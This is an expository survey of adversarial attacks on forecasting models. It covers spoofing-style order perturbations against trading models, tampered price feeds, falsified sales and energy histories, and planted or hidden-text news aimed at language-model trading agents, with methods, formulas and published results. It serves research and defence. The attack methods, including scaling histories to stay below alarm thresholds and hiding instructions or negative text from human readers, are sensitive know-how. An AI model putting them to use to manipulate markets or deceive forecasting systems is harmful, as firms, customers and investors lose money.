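Spoofers work by rules of thumb. A rival that wants to calculate the most damaging orders, as in projected gradient descent, must first deal with two unknowns.

A trading firm keeps its model secret, but a rival can train its own model, called a *surrogate*, on public market data, calculate a perturbation that misleads the surrogate, and use it against the firm's model. If the perturbation misleads the firm's model as well, it has *transferred*. Transfer is likely when the two models have learned the same fragile features. Zeng and colleagues consider transfer the realistic way to attack financial models whose design is private.

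The second is the future. A photograph is complete before anyone alters it. A model that forecasts from the last minute of the order book takes in orders that arrive throughout that minute, so the rival has to place its first orders before it has seen the rest of the input. It needs a universal perturbation, worked out in advance. Since a network's gradient varies from input to input, the attacker searches for a list of orders $a$ that works well on average over many recorded minutes $x_i$:

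$$\min_a \sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i(a)),\,t\big).$$

Here $\delta_i(a)$ is the change that the orders make to minute $i$, and $t$ is the forecast the attacker wants. The attack has to be targeted because the attacker can't know which forecast will be correct. A rival that plans to sell might choose "the price will rise" as $t$.

### An attack that uses only orders

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, using recorded Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Every hundredth of a second, they averaged the ten best prices on each side of the book, weighted by size. A model received sixty seconds of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds.

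For each stock, they trained a linear classifier, a multilayer network with four hidden layers of 8,000 units, and an LSTM, which is a network that processes a series in order and carries a memory from step to step. On days held back from training, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even profitable trading models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

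The attacker could add whole shares at any of the twenty prices. A simulator kept each order in the recorded book until a trade took place at that price, then counted the order as filled and removed it. Goldblum and colleagues designed the simulator so that they could calculate gradients through it and see how each possible order would change the model's loss. They raised the loss in up to 200 small steps. The attack ended when the model gave a wrong answer or when the orders would have needed more than $100,000 of capital. For comparison, they also placed random orders with a budget of more than $2 million.

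| Stock | Model | Clean accuracy | Change with random orders (points) | Change with chosen orders (points) | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Multilayer | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Multilayer | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
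| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Multilayer | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

On Ford data, the adversarial orders cut the multilayer network's accuracy by 29 points, to about 7%. Random orders with more than twenty times the budget cut it by 3 points. The successful attacks on this network increased the number of shares in the order book by only 0.4%. They cost the attacker less than $1 on average, before fees, because few orders filled and prices afterwards rose about as much as they fell.

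An accuracy of 7% is far worse than guessing. The attacker could push accuracy that low only because it knew the right answer each time and could leave the model's own mistakes alone. It also knew the model's weights and saw the whole minute before placing any orders. Goldblum and colleagues call this scenario entirely unrealistic and treat the results as a measure of how sensitive the models are.

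The attack nearly failed on Nvidia. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time and Ford shares about $9, so $100,000 would buy roughly 560 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Because orders must be for whole shares, the attacker could move Nvidia's average only in coarse steps, and rounding distorted the fine adjustments computed from the gradient.

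For a more realistic test, Goldblum and colleagues calculated universal perturbations from Ford's training data. Each was a fixed schedule of orders, specifying when in the minute to place each order and how far from the best price. A penalty in the search kept the orders small compared with the rest of the order book. They then tested each schedule on minutes not used in the search, and counted a model as fooled when the schedule changed a correct prediction to the attacker's target.

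| Victim | Fooled by orders calculated on the linear model | Fooled by orders calculated on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multilayer | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These schedules added about 1% to the shares in the book. Dropping the penalty helped the attacker only a little. One unpenalised schedule fooled the model on 157 of 341 eligible minutes and added 3.8% to the book, while a penalised one fooled it on 123 and added 0.9%.

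The LSTM had looked the most resistant under direct attack, but the transferred orders fooled it most often. Goldblum and colleagues suspect *gradient masking*, in which harmful input changes exist but the model's gradient is a poor guide to finding them. A firm that tested the LSTM only with direct attacks would have overestimated its robust accuracy.

The universal results are the most relevant to an ordinary rival, but they are weaker than they look. They count only forecasts that were originally correct, and the models were wrong nearly two thirds of the time. This test also did not include a comparison with random orders, so some of the forecasts that changed may have changed under almost any disturbance.

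The calculated orders resembled spoofing, although nothing in the search referred to spoofing. In one example, they clustered far from the best price, where they were unlikely to fill. To make a model predict a fall, the universal schedule placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as feigned downward momentum, but sell orders raise the size-weighted average, so the schedule makes the average dip and then recover. It seems more likely that, as they also suggest, the model had learned that the average tends to return to its usual level, so it predicted a fall after an artificial rise.

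### Attacks through the price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher success rates but gives the attacker far more power. The attacker controls the stream of prices that a broker sends to a trading program, and could be a dishonest broker, a hacker who has compromised the broker, or someone who intercepts the data on the way. An ordinary rival is in none of these positions. In the terms used earlier, most versions of this attack are intrusions, and the dishonest broker abuses a privileged role.

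The researchers used minute-by-minute share prices of large US companies. Each model received 17 features calculated from the last 25 minutes, such as recent returns and trends, and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. Three networks of different designs were right 66% to 68% of the time on new data. The researchers then used 120 samples from three trading days in January 2018 to search for universal perturbations that would make each network predict a rise. They tested these perturbations on data from the following six weeks.

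The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price. With them, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average across five stocks, including Google and Apple. Random changes of the same size shifted the rate of such predictions by no more than 2 percentage points. The attack usually weakened over the weeks and was least effective in the week of 2 February, when the market dropped sharply.

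The 92% includes samples for which the network would have predicted a rise without the attack. These were probably about half of the test samples, since half came from real rises. In a second test on fifteen stocks, the attack flipped 40% to 44% of predictions, while random changes flipped 16% to 18%. The damage is still serious, because a network that predicts a rise 92% of the time can't be right more than 58% of the time if the price rises half the time.

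A change of 0.02% is also large enough to matter compared with the five-minute price movement that the model is trying to predict. A trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so if a share typically moves 1% in a day and its moves in different periods are independent, it typically moves only about $1\%/\sqrt{78}\approx 0.11\%$ in five minutes. The perturbation is almost a fifth of that movement.

On IBM and Apple data, a perturbation calculated for one network made the other two predict a rise 93% to 95% of the time. But all three networks had the same training data and the same 17 features, calculated by the same code. Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code explains the result. They warn that many amateur traders may be exposed in the same way, because few trading programs are openly available and beginners tend to copy them.

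The altered prices were hard to detect. The researchers trained two detectors on examples of the exact perturbation they would later have to find, an advantage a real defender would be unlikely to have. A tenth of the data was altered. One detector, which compared each sample with the most similar training samples, failed to find the altered ones. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be useful. Both got worse over time. Detection requires a model of normal prices, which is nearly as hard to build as the forecasting model itself. Retraining the forecasting networks on altered data made their ordinary forecasts worse, and comparing prices from several brokers would work only if the attacker had not tampered with every broker's feed.

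Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked longer forecasts. The victim was N-HiTS, a forecasting network that used 100 days of a share's price to predict the next 20. Most attacks on forecasts try to make the error as large as possible, but someone who wants others to buy a share cares more about whether the forecast points up. Luszczynski therefore put the slope of the forecast, $m$, into the loss:

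$$\text{loss}=c\,e^{-t\,d\,m}.$$

The attacker sets $t$ to 1 for a rising forecast and to −1 for a falling one, and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. Lowering this loss tilts the forecast in the chosen direction. One version measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and another uses the slope of the best-fit line through all the points. The search works much like projected gradient descent, with a limit on the change to each day's price.

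With price changes limited to 2% of the share's median price, the first version of the attack doubled the average slope of the forecasts. Over 200 days of joined-up forecasts, the predicted rise grew from about $6.70 to about $13.50, while the average forecast error barely changed, from $2.15 to $2.26. A standard attack designed only to increase error raised it to $3.38 but hardly affected the slope. A firm that monitored only its average error could therefore miss the attack that matters more to a trader. A four-layer network trained to tell altered price histories from real ones was right 52% of the time for the first version and 56% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

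All of these attacks used the model's weights and altered up to 300 days of past prices. A rival can't change past prices by trading, so it would need access to the victim's data or software. Someone with that access might find simpler ways to cause harm. Luszczynski also tested only one type of forecasting model.

### From a wrong forecast to a profit

The Goldblum study is the closest of these to what a rival could do with an ordinary trading account, but it simplifies the real market in several ways. Its models were built for testing and were not meant to match those of professional firms, which may use individual orders, completed trades and the prices of other shares. More inputs could give an attacker more data to manipulate, but they would also make a surrogate harder to build, since the rival would have to guess which inputs the victim uses and how far ahead it forecasts. Neither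 Goldblum and colleagues nor Nehemya and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models with different inputs.

The simulator also fills all of the attacker's shares at a price as soon as anyone trades there, whereas on a real exchange a new order usually waits behind older ones. Real fake orders might therefore last longer and influence the forecast more than the simulated ones did. Delay, however, makes the attack harder. Nehemya and colleagues object that the book may have changed completely by the time the orders arrive, and conclude that the method suits only shares with little trading. Goldblum and colleagues had more success with heavily traded, cheap shares, but their simulator left out delay, so their results don't resolve this objection.

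The most important omission is probably the reaction of other traders. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* that a recording of past orders can't respond to a new one. In a real market, other programs would see the attacker's orders and change their own, and those changes would also reach the victim's model, where they might strengthen the false signal or mask it. If enough traders respond to fake demand by buying, the price rises, and a model that predicted a rise over ten seconds is correct. Its owner loses money later, when the fake orders disappear and the price falls back. Forecast accuracy on recorded data doesn't measure this loss.

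Newer simulators generate the whole market's response with a neural network, but they are not yet realistic enough to test these attacks reliably. When a large investor buys shares in many small pieces, the price typically rises during the buying and then falls by a third to a half of that rise. Nigmatulin and colleagues placed such orders in five neural simulators, for five Nasdaq shares. The price responded in every case, but they could not find the later fall in any simulator. An attack tested there might therefore seem to have a more lasting effect than it would in a real market. The experiment also used orders that trade immediately, so it provides little evidence about orders that a spoofer places and cancels.

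Simulated markets also drift away from real ones. In the study by Bismuth and colleagues, the gap between simulated and real Google orders grew to 3.1 times its initial size over 500 messages, or 2.3 times after additional training. Google's shares averaged roughly 260 messages a second in early 2026, so 500 messages last about two seconds, while the attacks on Ford and General Electric lasted up to sixty seconds.

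A rival that could reliably mislead a competitor's model would still have to make money from doing so. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) is one of the few studies to measure this, using a toy market with 40 investors and one *market maker*, a dealer that always offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The market maker raised its prices when the order book held more buy orders and lowered them when it held more sell orders. The attacker did not know this rule, so it trained a simple surrogate model to predict the next price move from the top twenty levels of the book. It then used the signs of the surrogate's gradients to place small orders at each level.

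The attack cut the market maker's median profit to 92% of its normal level, but similar orders placed at random cut it to 95%, so careful targeting accounted for only 3 points of the drop. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, nearly as much as the market maker's normal median profit of 54,000. Some of the gains went to ordinary investors, whose average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. A rival that badly wanted to hurt a competitor might accept such a loss, but on these figures the attack would be expensive.

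Unlike Miot's attacker, a spoofer has a plan for profiting from the market maker's mistakes, because it wants to sell shares it holds or buy shares cheaply. Still, a method that works in theory may not be profitable in practice. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which a trader could profit, on average, just by moving the price with its own purchases and sales. One program learned by trial and error, and another was given the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their parameters from data. At moderate volatility, the first program found profitable manipulations and did better than the second. At high volatility, no method found any, because random price movements hid the effect of the trader's own orders.

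In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and did much less harm to other traders in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily buy and sell large amounts. A rival with a modest budget would probably do better with a thinly traded share, provided the share price is low enough for the rival's orders to make fine adjustments.

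## Corrupted histories in sales, demand and energy forecasts

Many business forecasting models use a firm's own record of past sales, bookings or electricity use rather than an order book. A rival can't add to this record as openly as a trader posts orders on an exchange, but experiments show how much harm false entries can do once they are in it.

### Past values and chosen errors

A forecaster of this kind takes the last $L$ values of a series and returns the next $T$:

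$$(\hat x_{t+1},\dots,\hat x_{t+T})=f(x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t).$$

With $L=128$ and $T=30$, the model uses 128 days of sales to predict the next 30. A day later, the window moves forward, dropping the oldest value and adding the newest.

For a targeted attack, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, build the false forecast $y$ from the model's own clean one:

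$$y_\tau=a\,\hat x_\tau+c(\tau).$$

With $c=0$, setting $a=2$ doubles the forecast and $a=0.5$ halves it. A drift has $a=1$ and $c(\tau)=b\tau$. If $b=5$, the forecast is 5 units too high on the first day and 150 units too high on the thirtieth. A local offset changes the forecast on only a few chosen days.

A negative $a$ turns the forecast upside down, so that a predicted rise becomes a fall. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, do this to forecasts of electricity prices. They reflect each hour's price around the day's mean $\mu$ and triple the swings:

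$$y_\tau=\mu-3(\hat x_\tau-\mu).$$

If the mean is €80 and the model predicts €60 for noon, the target for noon is €140. A factory that relied on that forecast would stop work during an hour when prices are low. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to move the forecast towards the target. The attacker doesn't need the real future prices, because the target depends only on the model's original predictions.

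### Attacks that use only the model's outputs

Without the weights, an attacker cannot calculate a gradient, but it can estimate one if the model will answer questions. It raises one input slightly, notes the forecast, lowers the same input, and notes the forecast again:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ means a change to input $i$ alone. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,003 bags of coffee when last week's sales are 10 bags higher than recorded and 997 when they are 10 bags lower. The slope is $6/20=0.3$, so each false bag added to last week's sales raises the forecast by about 0.3 bags.

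Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries for every input, or 256 for a history of 128 points, and the attacker must repeat them after each step. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries, not enough for two full estimates, which may be why this was the weakest attack they tried.

Their random search did better. It picks a direction from a prepared list and moves the history a small step that way. If the forecast gets worse, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the history unchanged and picks another direction. A direction can change a single day or follow a pattern over many days. Patterns made of short waves, called wavelets, worked best.

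Forecasting services are more exposed to such queries than a retailer's private weekly forecast. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), a study of electricity networks, warns that attackers can query cloud-hosted forecasters without entering the operator's network.

### Six pretrained forecasters

Firms can also download a forecaster already trained on time series from many fields and use it without further training. This removes much of the secrecy that protects a private model, since a rival can download the same weights. The rival still needs the firm's history, or a good guess at it, to work out what to change.

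Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models on eight datasets covering sales, electricity, solar power, traffic, weather, births, cloud computing and the temperature of power transformers. The attacker could change the most recent quarter, half or three quarters of the 128-point history, or all of it. Each change could be no larger than the variance of the history multiplied by a factor, which took four values from 0.25 to 1.

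The size of the permitted changes depends heavily on that scaling. If the history has a standard deviation of 1, the largest permitted change is between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation. For raw sales with a standard deviation of 100, the same formula would permit changes of 2,500 units or more.

They measured damage relative to each model's clean error:

$$\text{relative damage}=\frac{\text{error under attack}-\text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}.$$

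A value of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means it doubled the error. The results for the sales data are averages over all sixteen combinations of limits.

| Model | Clean error as a share of sales | Relative damage, white-box | Relative damage, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 80% | 45.3 | 4.0 |
| UniTS | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Moirai | 129% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| TimeMoE | 87% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
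| Chronos | 75% | not tested | 0.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | 144% | not tested | 2.2 |

TimesFM and UniTS were about equally accurate on clean sales data, but the white-box attack added 45 times the clean error to TimesFM's forecasts and 1.5 times to UniTS's. A firm that compared them only on past data would have had no reason to prefer UniTS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UniTS is more robust because it was trained on several tasks at once, though they did not train a single-task version to test this.

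TimeMoE's low white-box figure is misleading. Random search degraded its forecasts more than projected gradient descent did, which suggests gradient masking, as in the LSTM trading model.

The figure of 45 also overstates the danger from a careful rival. Taken at face value, it means an error of roughly 37 times actual sales. Forecasts for a shop that sells ten units a day would be off by hundreds of units, and somebody would surely check the data.

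The targeted attacks are more worrying for that reason. The researchers measured how far each attack closed the gap between the clean forecast and the attacker's target. Averaged over the datasets, the white-box attack on TimesFM closed 70% of the gap when the target was half the clean forecast and 78% when it was a mild drift. Random search closed 61% and 63%, so knowing the weights helped much less than it did when the aim was to cause the largest possible error. Chronos's forecasts hardly moved towards any target, and attempts to halve UniTS's forecasts pushed them further from the target. Changing only a few days of the forecast was much harder with every model.

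Recent values had the most influence. Zhang and colleagues recorded the 25 points with the largest gradients in each history, and these clustered near the end. An attacker therefore gains most from changing the newest entries, which a firm has also had the least time to check.

Longer histories improved accuracy on clean data but increased the error under attack. When a white-box attack could alter half the points, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 points raised that error more than sevenfold, partly because the attacker could alter 256 points instead of 64.

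### One change for every forecast

These attacks treat each forecast separately, which lets them make changes that a real attacker could not. Tuesday's sales appear in Wednesday's input window and in every later one until they drop out. An attack that recalculates its changes for each window might add 20 units to Tuesday's sales in one forecast and subtract 20 in the next, but once a firm has recorded a false sale, it stays the same in every window.

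Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, allowed only one change to each recorded value, of up to 10%. They added up the gradients from every window that contained the value and moved it in the direction that did the most harm to the forecasts overall. On road-traffic data, this raised one network's squared error by 15%. Most attacks that could change the same value differently in each window raised it by 60% to 105%.

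The consistent attack raised squared error by an average of 2% on traffic data, 6% on transformer data and 8% on electricity use when tested against networks other than the one used to calculate the changes. Even these increases overstate what a live attacker could achieve, because the calculation used the true future values and windows that had not yet occurred. *INTARG* (2026) comes closer to live conditions, with an attacker that uses a short stored history as data arrive and acts only when the model is confident.

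Su and colleagues also found that longer histories made attacks weaker, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. Su's team tested lengths from 48 to 120 on a single network, so neither result shows how history length affects attacks on forecasting models in general.

### State-space forecasters

One reason the effect of length might differ is that some models let an old disturbance fade while others let it grow. This is easiest to see in a *state-space model*, which summarises the past in a few numbers called the state. At each step it updates the state $s$ from the newest observation $u$, and reads the forecast off the state:

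$$s_{k+1}=As_k+Bu_k,\qquad \hat y_k=Cs_k.$$

If the state is a single number and $B=1$, 10 false units shrink to about 1 after ten more steps when $A=0.8$, but grow to about 16 when $A=1.05$.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies Spacetime, a neural network that stacks layers of this kind. Without the nonlinear parts, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the history. The worst change of size 1 to the history then moves the forecast by the largest singular value of $H$, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. When disturbances grow inside the part of the model that processes the history, the bound on the damage rises exponentially with the length of the history. When they grow inside the part that produces the forecast, the bound rises with how far ahead the model predicts. In small experiments on a noisy wave,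 the damage increased in both cases.

They also replaced the usual cap on the size of the changes with a detector. The attacker may change the history by any amount the detector doesn't flag, which is closer to the limit a real attacker faces. Their main test forecast one customer's hourly electricity use for the next 12 hours from 84 hours of history. After training on attacked histories, the model had an average error of about 46 kilowatts on clean data. Attacks that evaded detection raised the error to 108 kilowatts with one detector and 225 with another.

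Anand and Pappas then built an attack that doesn't use the model. It relies on a good forecaster's predictions being close to the truth and, over a short range, growing in proportion to the history. If true sales next week will be 1,000 and the alarm sounds when the forecast is off by 150, the attacker multiplies the whole history by slightly less than 1.15. This raises the forecast by nearly 150 without setting off the alarm.

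On a dataset of US births, scaling raised the average error from 379 to 922, whereas the gradient attack used for comparison raised it only to 379.5. The result shows that an attacker may not need a sophisticated search, but it doesn't show that scaling is the better method, because the gradient attack took very small steps. The calculation requires the alarm threshold and the true future values, though a rival could substitute its own forecast for those values.

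### False temperatures and electricity demand

The attacks above all change the series being forecast. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) changed only the temperatures that a forecaster collects from an online weather service and left the record of past demand alone. People heat and cool their homes according to the real weather, so a false temperature changes the forecast without changing demand.

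One study trained three neural networks to predict Switzerland's electricity demand and let an attacker change each temperature input by up to 4°F (about 2°C). In the first attack, the attacker trained a substitute model on the same data, used it to work out which temperature changes to make, and applied those changes to the real model's inputs. In the second, the attacker estimated the real model's gradients from its forecasts.

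| Network | Clean error | Error, transferred attack | Error, query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Recurrent | 1.6% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| LSTM | 1.5% | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Chen and colleagues fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators. High forecasts made the operator start generators it did not need, which cost money. Low forecasts were more dangerous because they left too few generators ready. Over 70 simulated days, the low forecasts led the operator to cut off some customers on 19 days under the transferred attack and 22 under the query-based one.

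The transferred attack was built using a model trained on exactly the same data as the victim model, which attackers don't usually have. A commercial rival also doesn't normally control a weather service. It would have to break into the service or alter the data in transit, which is an intrusion even if the forecaster's own computers are untouched.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A forecast error costs money only through decisions based on the forecast. Suppose a retailer buys coffee at $6 a bag and sells it at $10, and unsold bags are worthless. Demand next week follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 bags and a standard deviation of 100.

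One more bag earns $4 if it sells and loses $6 if it doesn't. The retailer should keep adding bags until the chance of selling the next one falls to 60%, because $0.6\times4=0.4\times6$. That happens at 0.253 standard deviations below the mean, an order of about 975 bags. With $D$ for demand and $Q$ for the order, the expected profit is

$$10\,E[\min(D,Q)]-6Q .$$

If an attacker shifts the forecast but true demand stays the same, the retailer applies the same rule to the wrong mean.

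| Forecast mean | Order | Expected sales | Expected unsold bags | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 825 | 823 | 2 | $3,284 |
| 1,000 | 975 | 946 | 29 | $3,614 |
| 1,030 | 1,005 | 963 | 42 | $3,596 |
| 1,150 | 1,125 | 995 | 130 | $3,200 |

Raising the forecast to 1,150 costs the retailer $414, about 11% of its expected profit, while raising it to 1,030 costs only $18. The first error is five times as large but costs over twenty times as much, because close to the best order, the profit from extra sales almost covers the loss on extra unsold bags. An attack small enough to go unnoticed may therefore do little damage.

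In this example, a forecast that is 150 bags too high costs more than one that is 150 too low, because each unsold bag loses $6 and each missed sale only $4. A rival might still prefer the low forecast because it leaves about 177 would-be buyers without coffee, compared with 54 in a normal week, and some of them may go to the rival's shop.

In other decisions, the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. If a false forecast is €20 too high in every hour, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and a factory that must make a fixed amount each day loses nothing. A smaller error that swaps cheap and expensive hours can cost the factory money. When the attacker's changes were small enough to be hard for a person to spot, the factories kept about 90% of the savings from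 flexible production, even though the attacker knew the forecasting model's weights.

### Repairing an altered history

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) points out that retraining a large pretrained forecaster to resist attacks takes a lot of computation and often makes it less accurate on unaltered data. Some researchers therefore leave the model unchanged and check its inputs.

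The most recent of these defences, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), checks an electricity-use history for internal inconsistencies, for example by forecasting the later part from the earlier part and comparing the forecast with the recorded values. In one comparison it caught 96% of attacked histories and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. When it flags a history, it finds a similar clean period from the same customer and uses that period to set how strongly it smooths out rapid fluctuations.

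The repairs removed 35% to 83% of the distortion in the histories but only 9% to 45% of the distortion this caused in TimesFM's forecasts, so a mostly repaired history can still produce a misleading forecast. The repair also needs a suitable past period, which 94% of flagged histories had in normal conditions but only 55% had for rare events. A retailer's rare events would include product launches and unusual holiday seasons, which may be when a rival would most want to interfere.

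Smoothing is also poorly suited to the simplest attack, multiplying a history by 1.15, because this adds no extra rapid fluctuations to remove. Shi and colleagues did not test that case, but their detector might still catch it if the change began abruptly.

### Which histories a rival could alter

Most of these experiments give the attacker direct access to the series. Zhang and colleagues mention someone intercepting data in transit, and Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the electricity meters. An ordinary competitor has neither form of access, so it would have to create false events that the firm records as real.

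Buying the product is the obvious way to add false sales, but it is expensive and can leave the retailer better off. If the rival buys 150 bags in one week to make demand look 15% higher, it pays $1,500. The retailer earns $600 on the sale, more than the $414 it would lose from over-ordering once. A single week of purchases may not be enough, because the coffee forecaster described earlier also uses average sales over thirteen weeks, which 150 extra bags raise by only about 12. Raising that average by 150 would take 1,950 bags and cost $19,500.

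Orders that the rival can cancel or return are much cheaper, and in this case the weight that models give to recent values helps the rival. If the rival orders on Saturday and cancels on Tuesday, Sunday's forecast still counts the order. The retailer can exclude orders until the customer has paid and the return period has passed, but then the model loses its most recent evidence about real demand.

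Bookings are more exposed to manipulation, as unpaid reservations on an airline flight showed in May 2022. Held seats make demand look low if the firm counts completed sales, but high if it counts reservations.

A rival using such methods has much less freedom than the attackers in the experiments. Sham orders can only increase recorded orders, in whole units and from today onwards, whereas Zhang and colleagues let every chosen point move up or down, including points months in the past. The rival can't create a delicate pattern of rises and falls, but can add a steady stream of extra orders. This resembles the scaling attack of Anand and Pappas, although it would inflate only the newest part of the history.

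Series that record small quantities are also easier to distort. A company would have to change its own electricity use by 65 to 95 megawatts to move Switzerland's recorded demand by 1%. At a small online shop that sells twenty units of a product each week, three sham orders would raise that week's recorded sales by 15%.

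## False news and posts read by trading models

A rival can add to the news that a trading model reads just by publishing something, whereas falsifying a firm's sales history requires sham orders.

### From headline to trade

Traders were turning financial news into numerical signals nearly two decades before large language models arrived, according to *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026). The usual signal is a *sentiment score*, a rating of how good or bad a text is for a company's share price.

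Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system of this kind. A language model decides which company a headline is about and scores the headline from −1 to 1. The system averages each company's scores for the day, then averages the last seven days to get $\bar s$. A separate network predicts $\Delta$, the proportional change in the share price by the next day. A weighted sum combines the two:

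$$\text{signal}=w_p\,\Delta+w_n\,\bar s .$$

The system buys the share if the signal is above a threshold, bets on a fall if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise takes no position.

Averaging limits the effect of one false headline. Suppose four accurate headlines today score 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, an average of 0.3, and the previous six days also averaged 0.3. A false headline that scores −0.9 cuts today's average to 0.06, but the seven-day average falls only to about 0.27.

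Newer systems use an *agent*, a program in which a language model reads prices and news, decides what to trade and places the orders. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts in 2026, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. An agent doesn't have to average what it reads, so a single post can be enough to trigger a trade.

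It is hard to say how many professional firms trade this way. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in finance, and 19 said that using AI for news sentiment or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. The sample is small, and the researchers chose whom to invite.

### False evidence, small changes and hidden instructions

The attacks on price feeds and sales histories made small changes to numbers, often in directions computed from a gradient. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has to add, remove or replace whole words. A false news report also describes an event that would change a careful investor's mind if it were true, so it counts as a small change only if the attacker's budget is measured in posts. The attack works because the model doesn't check the claim, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's fragile features.

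A false report also differs from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions for a language model to do something its owner never asked for, such as abandoning its trading rules. A false report contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for planted ones will not detect it. The agent trades on the false news because its owner has already told it to trade on news.

The best-known precedent predates these agents. On 23 April 2013, hackers from the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in market value. Wang and Saxena say this took three minutes, while Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, say 60 seconds. Both take the figures from earlier accounts.

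Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part, so it is unclear how much of the selling came from programs. The case was also an intrusion, because the hackers broke into a trusted news agency's account to use its credibility. But people have planted false financial reports without hacking anyone. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) gives the example of a false report about the company Farmland Partners, written by people who had already bet that its share price would fall.

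### Small edits to tweets and headlines

The closest textual equivalent of a numerical perturbation is a change of wording that leaves the meaning almost intact. Xie and colleagues tried this on three networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall. Because an attacker can't edit other people's tweets, they added a copy of a real tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym. To choose the tweet and the word, they treated each yes-or-no choice as a number between 0 and 1 and used the gradients of the victim's model to guide the search.

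The added tweet reversed 12% to 20% of correct predictions, depending on the network and the search method, while randomly chosen changes reversed 5% to 12%. Replacing the original tweet worked much better, but that requires control of someone else's account. In a two-year trading simulation that started with $10,000, the strategy lost money even without the attack, and the attack added $3,200 to its losses.

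The experiments behind IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* used gradients from the victim's model to search for adversarial tweets. The simulation took share prices from historical records, so no tweet could move them. The experiments therefore don't establish one researcher's claim in the article that someone who wants to manipulate stock prices needs no access to an investor's model or data.

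Rizvani and colleagues assumed an attacker with less knowledge of the target system but more control over the news. The attacker knows only that the system reads headlines and trades a certain share, and can alter the headlines about that company for one day. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with letters from another alphabet that look the same, so the language model fails to match the headline to the company. The other adds negative text that formatting hides from human readers.

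With FinBERT, a language model specialised in finance, changed letters prevented a match for 99% of headlines, and hidden text reversed the sentiment of 66%. The researchers then repeatedly ran a 14-month trading simulation with ten large US companies, attacking one company on one day in each run. The changed letters lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the hidden text lowered it by 3.2. In the worst case, each attack lowered the return by 17.7 points when used on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. But changing letters in Nvidia headlines one day later raised the return by 4.6 points.

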